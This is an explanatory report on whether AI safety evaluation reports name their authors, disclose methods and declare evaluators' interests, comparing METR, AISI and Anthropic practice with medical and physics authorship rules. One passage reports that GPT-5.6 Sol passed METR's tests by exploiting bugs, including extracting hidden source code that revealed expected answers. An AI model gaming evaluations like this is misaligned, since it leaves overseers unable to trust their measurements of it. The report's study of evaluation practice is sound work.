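# Named authors, disclosed methods and conflict-of-interest statements in AI safety evaluation reports

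## What is an AI evaluation report, and what does it mean to answer for one?

An AI evaluation report is a published account of tests on an AI model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards, with conclusions about the risk the model poses. AI companies write such reports about their own models, while outside research groups and government institutes write them about models that other people built. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists three decisions that depend on evaluations at that company: whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards to release with it, and what safety research to do next. Lawmakers want to use the same kind of evidence, and CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes a push in California and dozens of countries to make AI audits compulsory. It is a separate question whether readers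 of these reports should also learn who ran the tests, exactly how, and with what interest in the outcome, and publishers' practices differ.

### From a question to a risk conclusion

In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, could break into a company's network and take it over without human help. AISI's staff had built a simulated company network for this purpose, called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which the staff estimate would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the staff gave the model access to the network, directed it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) on each of ten attempts. The model completed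 all 32 steps three times and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone has given it access.

Counting the steps a model completes is easy, but designing the test and interpreting the results require judgement. People at AISI decided that a network with no active defenders was a fair first stand-in for a company, estimated that the task would take a human 20 hours, and chose the token budget. Scores were still rising at 100 million tokens, so the model might do better than three out of ten with a larger budget. The model never finished another simulation, Cooling Tower, which concerns industrial control systems. Because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, AISI's staff decided that this did not show it to be bad at attacking industrial equipment. The largest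 judgement was how far the simulation results applied to real networks. These often have defenders, and a real intruder faces consequences for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether the model could beat a well-defended system. Another team might have drawn a stronger or weaker conclusion from the same ten runs.

*Elicitation* means the prompts, tools, attempts and other help that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools and keeps track of its work. Both can change a score substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites AISI results in which a tenfold larger budget improved performance by up to 59%. The playbook also uses *evaluation* for a single test and *assessment* for the broader judgement about whether all the evidence supports a claim. Most evaluation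 reports contain some of each. In these terms, the ten attempts were an evaluation, and the sentence about weakly defended companies was an assessment.

Sometimes the score itself depends on the evaluator's judgement. METR, an American research nonprofit, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR sets over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the time horizon from the model's successes and failures. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often passed by exploiting bugs in the test, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's usual rule counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting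 them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regarded none of these numbers as robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

The conclusion of an evaluation report may rest on people's judgement instead of tests. By February 2026 Anthropic's models had come close to the top score on most of the company's tests of autonomous research, and METR observed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic therefore based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that research on loss of human control over AI is generally like this, because it has no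 settled methods and so its conclusions depend on judgement that outsiders cannot inspect. Readers who have the data can recheck a count but not an opinion, so it is natural to ask who the 16 staff were.

### Who publishes, and what they have at stake

A *system card* is a developer's report on its own model, usually issued at release (some companies prefer "model card" or "model report"). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers abilities, safeguards, users' wellbeing, honesty and alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its makers intended). The developer knows the system better than anyone and has the most to gain or lose from the findings. A reassuring result clears the way to sales, and a worrying one can mean delay or costly safeguards, which is why Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, warn of developers' vested interest in favourable findings.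 But a company that misses a hazard may have to explain it after release. Developers also want their findings to be believed. OpenAI says it invites outside testers to validate safety claims, protect against blind spots and build public trust. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds that outside testers can supply expertise a company lacks, in biosecurity for instance.

Those outside testers are *third-party evaluators*, organisations that test or review models they did not build, such as METR and Apollo Research. They need a reputation for independence, but their position makes it hard to earn. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) points out that safety testing depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find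 that evaluators often get little time, information or access to the model. An evaluator who displeases a company may not be invited back. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, identifies another pressure, the prospect of a well-paid job at the company under test. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

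In September 2026, several AI companies called for *embedded evaluators*, third-party evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. This should ease the shortage of information, but it also brings evaluators closer to the people they evaluate. It is still unclear how much access they will get. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised.

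AISI, by contrast, is a government institute. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its purpose as equipping governments with "an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems". AISI has no model to sell and does not depend on winning the next contract. But an institute that tests models before release needs the developer's help unless a law requires the developer to cooperate, and its staff serve a government that may have its own views about the AI industry. The institute would also lose its standing with the ministers who rely on it if it raised a false alarm or missed a danger.

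### Three separate demands

People who ask for more openness in these reports may want publishers to name the people who did the work, publish the methods, or declare the evaluators' interests. These requests are easy to confuse, but a publisher can meet any one of them without meeting the others.

A report can disclose its methods without naming its authors. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides the analysis code and raw data, and the code gives the same output whoever wrote it. Publishing methods improves *reproducibility*, the degree to which outsiders can repeat a test from its description and get the same result. In its playbook, OpenAI asks for details that support this, including the harness, the budget, the number of attempts and the checks for cheating. Its list of what reports should contain does not include evaluators' names or interests.

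A declaration of interests can also omit names. A *conflict of interest* is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias an evaluator, or could reasonably seem to. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a disclosure by METR that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". The disclosure does not identify the people involved. Gyges credits METR for candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. Staufer and colleagues suggest that publishers could anonymise and pool information about evaluators' backgrounds where privacy is a concern.

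Naming authors doesn't guarantee that a report discloses anything else. A company could list forty authors on a report that omits both the number of attempts and the source of funding.

In practice, reports disclose the three to different degrees. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (reported fully). The average was 1.15 for the description of the test procedure, 0.75 for the evaluators' expertise and background, and 0.15 for how the publisher chose and paid them. The scoring was coarse and measured only what the reports disclosed, not whether the work was good, but the gap is wide. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for transparent methods and disclosed conflicts, but none of its five conditions requires anyone to publish an evaluator's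 name. The letter refers to AEF-1, the forum's December 2025 standard and checklist on independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations.

### What a name can do

Even when a report discloses methods and interests, naming its authors also helps them get credit for their work. A scientist whose best work appears only under an *organisational byline*, with the organisation as sole author, may struggle to show a future employer what she did. Names also make it clearer who is responsible. If METR's treatment of cheating had been a mistake, it would be harder for everyone to avoid responsibility if the report identified who made the choice. Names also give outsiders someone to question. The person who decided to count exploits as failures can explain why, and others can publicly point out errors in that reasoning.

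Readers who know evaluators' names can check the people as well as the results. The experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that the field judges evaluators mostly informally, by impressions of their past work and reputation, which is difficult when an evaluator is unnamed. Names also help readers assess evaluators' interests. TIME reported that Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI, and that she described herself as one of its most openly critical employees. Readers can weigh both facts because her name is public, which they could not do if a report mentioned only "some staff."

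Finally, naming evaluators ties their reputations to the result, in the hope that they will take more care, though they may not. Naming them can do little about how companies respond after publication. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 had drawn no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

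### Four ways of answering for a report

*Authorship* is a public claim to have done the work or written the text, but it can be vague on its own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains in a note that each listed author contributed significant writing, research or review to at least one section. The note is honest, but readers still can't tell a principal writer from someone who reviewed a single section. A *contributor statement* gives that detail by listing which named person did each part, such as designing the tasks, running the model or deciding what counted as cheating.

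A *sign-off* is a statement by an identified person that they approve the report and answer for it. The signer may have run none of the tests, but they take on the duty to satisfy themselves that others ran them properly. One person can sign off on a report with fifty contributors.

*Organisational responsibility* means that the institution answers for the document, whoever wrote it. Anthropic (2026) changed a benchmark score in its Opus 4.6 system card from 70.7% to 70.6%, and changed "all future models" to "all future frontier models" in its account of an earlier commitment. It published these corrections in a dated list under the company's name, without naming an individual. A document can also have named authors without the institution's backing. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for the British defence think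 tank RUSI, with a disclaimer that the views are their own and not necessarily RUSI's.

An organisation can answer only for what it was free to publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says the review concerned confidentiality and changed no conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

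A publisher can publicly name the person who answers for a report, or it can list only the organisation as author and give the person's name to a regulator. The regulator may then call the person in, check their qualifications and ask about their shareholdings. Naming someone confidentially is enough to establish who is responsible, but that person gets no public credit, and readers have to trust the regulator to make these checks.

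Publishers have serious reasons to withhold names. Evaluators who are named may receive threats. Because the work is collective, a short list of names can mislead, and a long one can spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels it. Some of the material is also secret, for commercial reasons or because it would help an attacker, so publishers practise *redaction*, removing material before publication, often at the request of the company under evaluation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix what outside assessors find before they publish. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want a time limit on redaction and would allow it only to protect a short list of interests, including intellectual property, privacy and public safety. They also want evaluators shielded from retaliatory lawsuits by the companies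 they work in.

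## Who is named in AI evaluation reports today, and do any rules require it?

Readers of evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 could usually find out what the evaluators had tested, but much less about the evaluators themselves. The best evidence comes from a survey by Staufer and colleagues of 20 reports on frontier models, the most capable of their day. Thirteen of the reports came from the companies that had built the models, and the other seven came from METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes.

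The researchers read each report by hand and scored it on nine points. Publishers did best on the limits of their findings (an average of 1.30 out of 2) and the scope of the tests (1.25). They averaged 0.75 for who the evaluators were, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid, which the researchers call integrity. A publisher could earn full marks by admitting a weakness. For example, it scored 2 for review if it wrote that nobody had reviewed the report and explained why.

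The researchers based the 0.75 on whether reports described the evaluators' expertise and their background, such as their track record, not on whether they named them. Twelve of the 20 reports covered expertise and three covered background. The paper on Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, has a long list of authors and still scored 0, presumably because readers can't tell from the list who ran the safety tests or what qualified them. A report with no names could have scored 2 if it had described its team as, say, four virologists with ten years of laboratory work behind them. We therefore can't tell from the survey how many reports were anonymous, but it does show that even readers who had the names often lacked the information to judge the evaluators.

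Only three reports earned full marks for describing the evaluators: the developers' own research papers on Cohere's Aya, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.5. In the published scores, developers averaged about 0.85 on this point and outside evaluators about 0.57. That gap means little, because the developers' average falls to 0.5 without those three papers.

The integrity result is harder to explain away because all seven outside reports scored 0. Outside evaluators have the most to gain from showing that they are independent, yet none of the seven explained how they were chosen or on what terms they worked. Three developers' papers scored 1, but they mostly described contracts with people hired to attempt the same tasks as the model for comparison, not the evaluators' own terms. One of the ten experts the researchers interviewed, who writes evaluation reports, attributed such omissions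 to lack of time or to a belief that the technical details were enough to prove quality. Both explanations are plausible for small teams working to a release deadline.

Disclosure also varied within organisations. The average scores of Google DeepMind's four documents across the nine points ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, and their scores on the evaluators' identity were 0, 0, 1 and 2. METR's reports on OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude scored 1 on that point, and its January 2025 update scored 0.

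### Anthropic and METR in 2026

Anthropic and METR often publish reports on the same models, so their recent reports allow a closer comparison. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 runs to more than 200 pages and covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. The title page has the company's name, a date and a web address, but no person's name appears there or in the table of contents.

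Some of the card's main conclusions are matters of judgement. Anthropic decided that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It holds this view "with some uncertainty". It also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less sure. The card attributes these judgements to "we" and does not name the people who made them.

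Outside contributors get credit mainly as organisations. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It thanks its external testers as a group and describes their contributions in the relevant sections. Two days after publishing its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic added a note that CAIS, an AI safety nonprofit, had contributed to one of the biological-risk tests. The correction is useful, but it doesn't name the researchers who did the work. Readers with questions about the September card can go to Anthropic's general Support page.

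Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the company's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It too lists no authors on its title page or in its table of contents. Both documents' tables of contents do identify one reviewer, the AI model Claude, by listing a section for its review of the assessment.

METR's short reports on new Anthropic models follow a similar pattern, though METR has become more open about its terms. Its June summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5 opens with the evidence and goes straight on to the results (METR, 2026). Its September summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 begins with a "note on independence", which explains that METR worked unpaid, wrote the first draft, and then let Anthropic review and edit the text (METR, 2026). The same note heads the summaries for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month (METR, 2026), and Claude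 Mythos 5.2, published in November (METR, 2026).

The note ends with METR's statement that it "signed off on this final text" from Anthropic's system card. The sign-off shows that METR endorses the text even though Anthropic had a chance to edit it, which matters when the text first appears in the developer's document. It doesn't identify who at METR gave the approval, and the suggested citation for each summary lists METR as the author.

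The company staff who give evidence to evaluators are equally hard to identify. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the company team that tracks AI research and development. METR also ran a few tests during ten business days of access. For Mythos 5.2, METR again gave weight to a questionnaire and a researcher interview when it judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor. Knowing an interviewee's seniority and any stake in the answer would help readers decide how far to trust such evidence.

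METR names people in some reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) lists Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes as contributors at the top of the page, with links to their staff profiles but no breakdown of their roles. METR's suggested citation gives them as the authors. They describe the review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. Anthropic removed nothing, and they say its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

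Another named team investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days in total on site at OpenAI and stated that they took no payment from the company for the work. Naming Greenblatt's employer shows readers that one of the three came from a different organisation.

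On 5 November, sixteen days after the misalignment review, METR published two reports on Anthropic. The longer one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much faster Anthropic is improving its models now that AI does part of the research. In the shorter one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Neither report's header lists contributors, and both suggested citations give METR as the author.

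The longer assessment took much more work than the misalignment review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

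Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Brinsa also notes that most but not all of the team agreed with the central estimate. METR's further estimate, that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration, was subjective. The report's header does not show whether the person who knew most about training models agreed with the majority.

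| Report in 2026 | Credited to | Stated ties and company control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Anthropic | Developer's report on its own model |
| METR on Mythos 5, June | METR | None at the head of the summary |
| Anthropic's Risk Report, August | Anthropic | Developer's report on its own models |
| METR's investigation at OpenAI, August, as noze describes it | Three people, with employers | No payment from OpenAI |
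| Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic | Developer's report; most tests run in-house |
| METR on Mythos 5.1, September | METR | Unpaid; Anthropic could review and edit |
| METR on Opus 5.5, September | METR | Unpaid; Anthropic could review and edit |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment risk, October | Three people, roles not separated | Anthropic could veto or redact; it redacted nothing |
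| METR on risks from automated research, November | METR | Anthropic could redact |
| METR on research acceleration, November | METR | Anthropic could redact, and removed most of the key evidence |
| METR on Mythos 5.2, November | METR | Unpaid; Anthropic could review and edit |

The clearest change since the 2025 baseline is in what METR discloses about its dealings with the companies. All seven outside reports in the survey scored 0 for integrity, but METR now routinely opens its reports with a statement about payment, editing or redaction. METR is less consistent about naming people, and two publishers are too few to represent the whole field on either practice.

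Team size may explain part of the difference between METR's reports. Three names fit in a header, and all three people can reasonably answer for a short review. A long investigation is harder to attribute because staff come and go, and some contribute only a calculation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR employees working in Anthropic's offices in October but names none of them. METR may also want to protect staff who disagreed with the majority or who must keep working with the people they assessed. But six names would also fit in a header, and a contributor statement could record who did what.

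Staff can still comment under their own names when a report has an organisational byline. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage Cotra wrote after the assessment's release, in which she credited the eleven weeks of work to "some of my colleagues" without naming them. She added that Anthropic seemed to her to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That is a firmer statement than METR's formal finding that the July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, although she was writing later and about a later state of affairs.

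Outside critics of these reports have also signed their work. A team at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's June system card with four of its earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* names Michael Riegler as the leader and lists five other contributors. The team found that Anthropic had reported some declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 contained comparable declines. It also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors on some points. Readers can direct questions about the criticism to Riegler, but it is less clear who was responsible for the headline.

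### What the rules require

Few official rules address who the evaluators are. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 governance documents, including laws, international declarations, voluntary standards and company policies, and recorded whether each one required or recommended reporting on the same nine points. Eleven covered the evaluators' identity and eight covered integrity. Among the six national or regional regulations, only the European Union's covered either. As with the reports, a document could be counted as covering identity if it called for evaluators' qualifications but not their names. Some entries are now out of date. The American one was President Biden's executive order, which has since been repealed, and the European one included a draft code.

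The final version of that code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, appeared in July 2025. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. They must explain their choice of evaluator to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. They must also assign responsibility for risk to specific levels of management. The code does not require them to publish evaluators' names or to have an officer sign the evaluation results.

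The AI Office is now working out what "qualified" and "independent" should mean. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an online workshop in July 2026 where experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposed scoring system. Evaluators would need expertise in the relevant field, skill in testing models, and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence, and the AI Office says its views may still change.

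A scoring system of this kind could indirectly require organisations to disclose names, because the AI Office can hardly judge whether an organisation has enough expertise without asking who works there. However, the AI Office could keep those names on file, and the public report could still carry only the organisation's name. The AI Office will also need to manage its own ties to organisations in this small field. METR, an obvious candidate for scoring, already provides it with technical assistance.

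Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to an official request, and the company pays the fine regardless of who wrote the information.

California's main law on the subject is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also give the public a way to contact the company, and a general support page appears to be enough. The law does not require the developer to use an outside evaluator, show that an evaluator is independent, name whoever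 did the tests, or have an officer sign the summary.

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The ban should catch a company that invents a test result, but it would rarely reach the judgements that many evaluation reports depend on. The attorney general would struggle to prove that a risk described as "low" was moderate, and that no reasonable person could have thought otherwise.

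Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The act follows California's approach to reporting, and it lets companies publish test results without naming the evaluators or having an officer sign. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and they apply to false statements as well as missing reports. These sums are small compared with the companies' revenue, so the embarrassment of a public case may matter more to them than the fine.

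Companies have also made promises about evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic adds that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it assesses and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Like the AI Office's similar idea of independence, this concerns the evaluator's position, so an evaluator could satisfy it without publishing any names. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

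In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance. It would also have required yearly outside audits, with the lead auditor's signature on each report. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not they were put to risky uses. He did not state any objection to the signatures, but the less strict SB 53, which followed a year later, requires neither signature.

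## What does a name on a scientific paper commit its author to?

California, New York and the EU all let companies publish AI evaluation reports without anyone's signature. Scientific journals are stricter about names, and medical editors have written down what a name commits its owner to. The best-known rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author is someone who meets all four of these conditions:

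1. They made a substantial contribution to the study's conception or design, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. They drafted the paper or reviewed its intellectual content critically.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to answer for the whole work, by making sure that somebody properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

The fourth condition is less demanding than it sounds. A statistician on a drug trial doesn't need to be able to interpret the patients' scans, but she must know which co-author interpreted them, trust that person's integrity, and make sure someone follows up if a reader of the paper finds something odd.

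The rules also protect junior staff. Everyone who meets the first condition should get the chance to meet the other three, so a team leader can't exclude an analyst by never showing her the draft. People who did less, such as those who only raised money, provided general supervision or polished the English, are not authors and belong in the acknowledgements, with a note of what they did.

### Who did what, and who answers for the whole

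Even when everyone listed as an author meets the four conditions, readers can't tell who did which part. NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*, an American standard since 2022, defines 14 roles that journals can use to show this: conceptualisation, methodology, software, investigation, validation, formal analysis, data curation, resources, visualisation, writing the first draft, reviewing and editing, supervision, project administration and funding acquisition. In AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, credit for methodology would go to the people who designed the simulated company network, credit for investigation to those who ran the ten attempts, and credit for validation to anyone who verified the results.

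NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* explain that the list is not meant to determine who counts as an author. The list also has no role for approving the final text or for deciding what the findings mean. The missing interpretation role matters little in a chemistry paper, where the authors usually argue for their interpretation at length. In an AI evaluation report, the interpretation may be a single sentence about risk, so a publisher that adopts CRediT should add a role for whoever decided on it.

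Journals also give two people special duties. The *corresponding author* deals with the journal and should be available after publication to answer criticism and requests for data. The *guarantor* takes responsibility for the content. *Authorship Matrix*, a proposal for recording contributions, criticises journals for blurring the two roles, and cites an earlier suggestion by Rennie and colleagues that a guarantor should have overseen and double-checked the entire project. Some journals require a guarantor. *Authorship and contributorship*, the policy of the British medical publisher BMJ, says every article must identify one, who accepts full responsibility for the work, had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish.

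### When a paper turns out to be wrong

ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control* treats errors of fact differently from matters of debate. If METR had published its GPT-5.6 Sol results in a medical journal, an error in calculating the time horizon would have called for a correction. A critic who thought METR should have counted the model's cheating differently would have had to write a letter to the editor. For a correction, the journal publishes a notice, posts a new dated version that lists the changes, and archives the old versions. An honest error that overturns the conclusions may lead to retraction, though the journal can republish a corrected paper if the underlying science still looks sound.

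Suspected misconduct is more serious for the individual. Misconduct includes inventing or falsifying data, plagiarism and deliberately hiding relevant interests. According to ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, the editor may publish an expression of concern while the author's institution investigates, and should retract the paper if the institution finds misconduct. Ideally the paper's authors write the retraction, but the editor can do it without them. The editor may then ask the institution to vouch for the author's other papers in the journal, because the earlier work of someone who committed fraud can't be assumed valid. An organisational byline makes it very hard for outsiders to check earlier work in this way, because if one evaluator at an institute had falsified results, readers would not know which of its other reports that person had worked on.

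The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, treats doubtful authorship as a fault in itself. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that the 2025 guidelines recommend retraction if a journal can't verify who wrote a paper or has serious concerns about accountability for the research. Authors accept clear duties, but these are only guidelines and nobody reliably enforces them. Andrew Grey, a New Zealand academic who has exposed many flawed papers, told Retraction Watch that a retraction notice can take many months to appear even after the journal has decided to retract. Institutions sometimes decline to investigate at all, and Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics updates retraction guidelines* lists such a refusal among the grounds for an expression of concern.

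### Guest authors and ghost authors

Author lists are often wrong. They may include a *guest author* (also "gift" or "honorary" author), who did too little to deserve authorship, or omit a *ghost author*, who did enough. *Authorship*, a discussion by journal editors, distinguishes ghost authors from ghostwriters, who help write a paper without qualifying as authors and whose help is not acknowledged.

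Guest authors are common, though estimates vary with the question. Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues (2024), in *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences*, pooled 19 surveys that asked researchers about one particular paper of theirs. When the surveys gave no definition, 26% of respondents thought at least one co-author had not earned a place, compared with 18% when the surveys referred them to the ICMJE conditions. The figure rose to 51% when respondents reported what their co-authors had done and the surveyors checked the answers against the conditions. Apparently many researchers don't regard a colleague who only found the money or supervised as a guest, although ICMJE would. The reviewers rated all the surveys as low in quality, and most had response rates below 50%, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Outside medicine, *And the credit goes to …*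 applied the ICMJE conditions to about 1,880 social science papers and found guests on 43% of them, but ghost authors on 3.4%.

Ghost authorship is much more common in research that companies run. In *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials*, Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2007) compared the original plans of 44 company-initiated drug trials with the resulting papers. In 33 trials (75%), someone who had written the plan, analysed the data or written the paper was not named in the paper, even in the acknowledgements. Most of these people were statisticians. Five of the plans named their author, who was a company employee in every case. None of the five was named in the paper, although one had been promised authorship in the plan.

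Two earlier surveys found ghost authors on only 13% and 11% of papers, but they covered other kinds of research and relied on authors to report the omissions themselves. The 75% figure comes from only 44 trials in the 1990s, so it is not a guide to drug research today. But companies still have the motive that Gøtzsche and colleagues suspect, which is that a paper seemingly written only by independent doctors is better marketing than one with the company's statistician on it. A similar concern is behind the dispute over a ghostwritten review of the weedkiller glyphosate.

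An AI company could gain in the same way if an outside evaluator's name appeared on work that the company's own staff had mostly done. METR guards against this by stating which evidence came from the company. Gøtzsche and colleagues suggest a further step, in which journals ask for the name and affiliation of whoever analysed the data.

### Papers with thousands of authors

ICMJE's conditions suit small teams better than teams of thousands. In 2015 the two largest experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with 5,154 authors. Physics Today's *First joint ATLAS and CMS paper sets record with 5154 authors* (2015) noted that nine of the paper's 33 pages dealt with the research and the rest listed the authors. A 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccines has since broken the record, according to Horizons' *A new world record for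 participating authors*.

ATLAS (2020), one of the two experiments, lists all its members alphabetically on every paper that uses its data, and keeps people on the list for a year after they leave. It explains that a result depends on the people who built and calibrated the detector and wrote its software as much as on those who did the final analysis. It argues that shorter lists would reward only that analysis and discourage the tedious work that comes before it.

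This shares credit fairly, but readers learn almost nothing from it about responsibility. ICMJE expects every member of a large author group to approve the manuscript and have full confidence in the others' work. Hardly anyone could honestly claim that confidence in 5,000 colleagues. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* concedes that the conditions "are not always practical".

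Physicists assign responsibility through internal review instead. ALICE (2019), the publication policy of another CERN experiment, requires analysts to write a note before anyone can show a preliminary physics result to outsiders. The note must record the data, the software versions, the selections and how the analysts calculated the uncertainties. A review committee examines the note, and the whole collaboration can read it. The analysts then present the result at an internal forum, and the working group's leaders and a physics board must approve it. Every figure in the collaboration's official repository has a named contact person. If an error later invalidates a preliminary figure, ALICE withdraws the figure and someone must document what went wrong.

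So the collaboration knows exactly whom to ask, but outsiders don't. ATLAS also records each analyst's contribution in an internal note, but opposes publishing these notes because it thinks they would draw recognition away from the people who keep the detector running. Readers have to trust the internal review, and they have some reason to. ALICE, for example, opens all its data to every member institute, so a mistaken analysis has to get past many competent colleagues who can check it and will have their own names on the paper. An AI company's staff may have neither the access to check the work nor the freedom to object, so "our internal process approved it" is a weaker assurance from a company than from a physics experiment.

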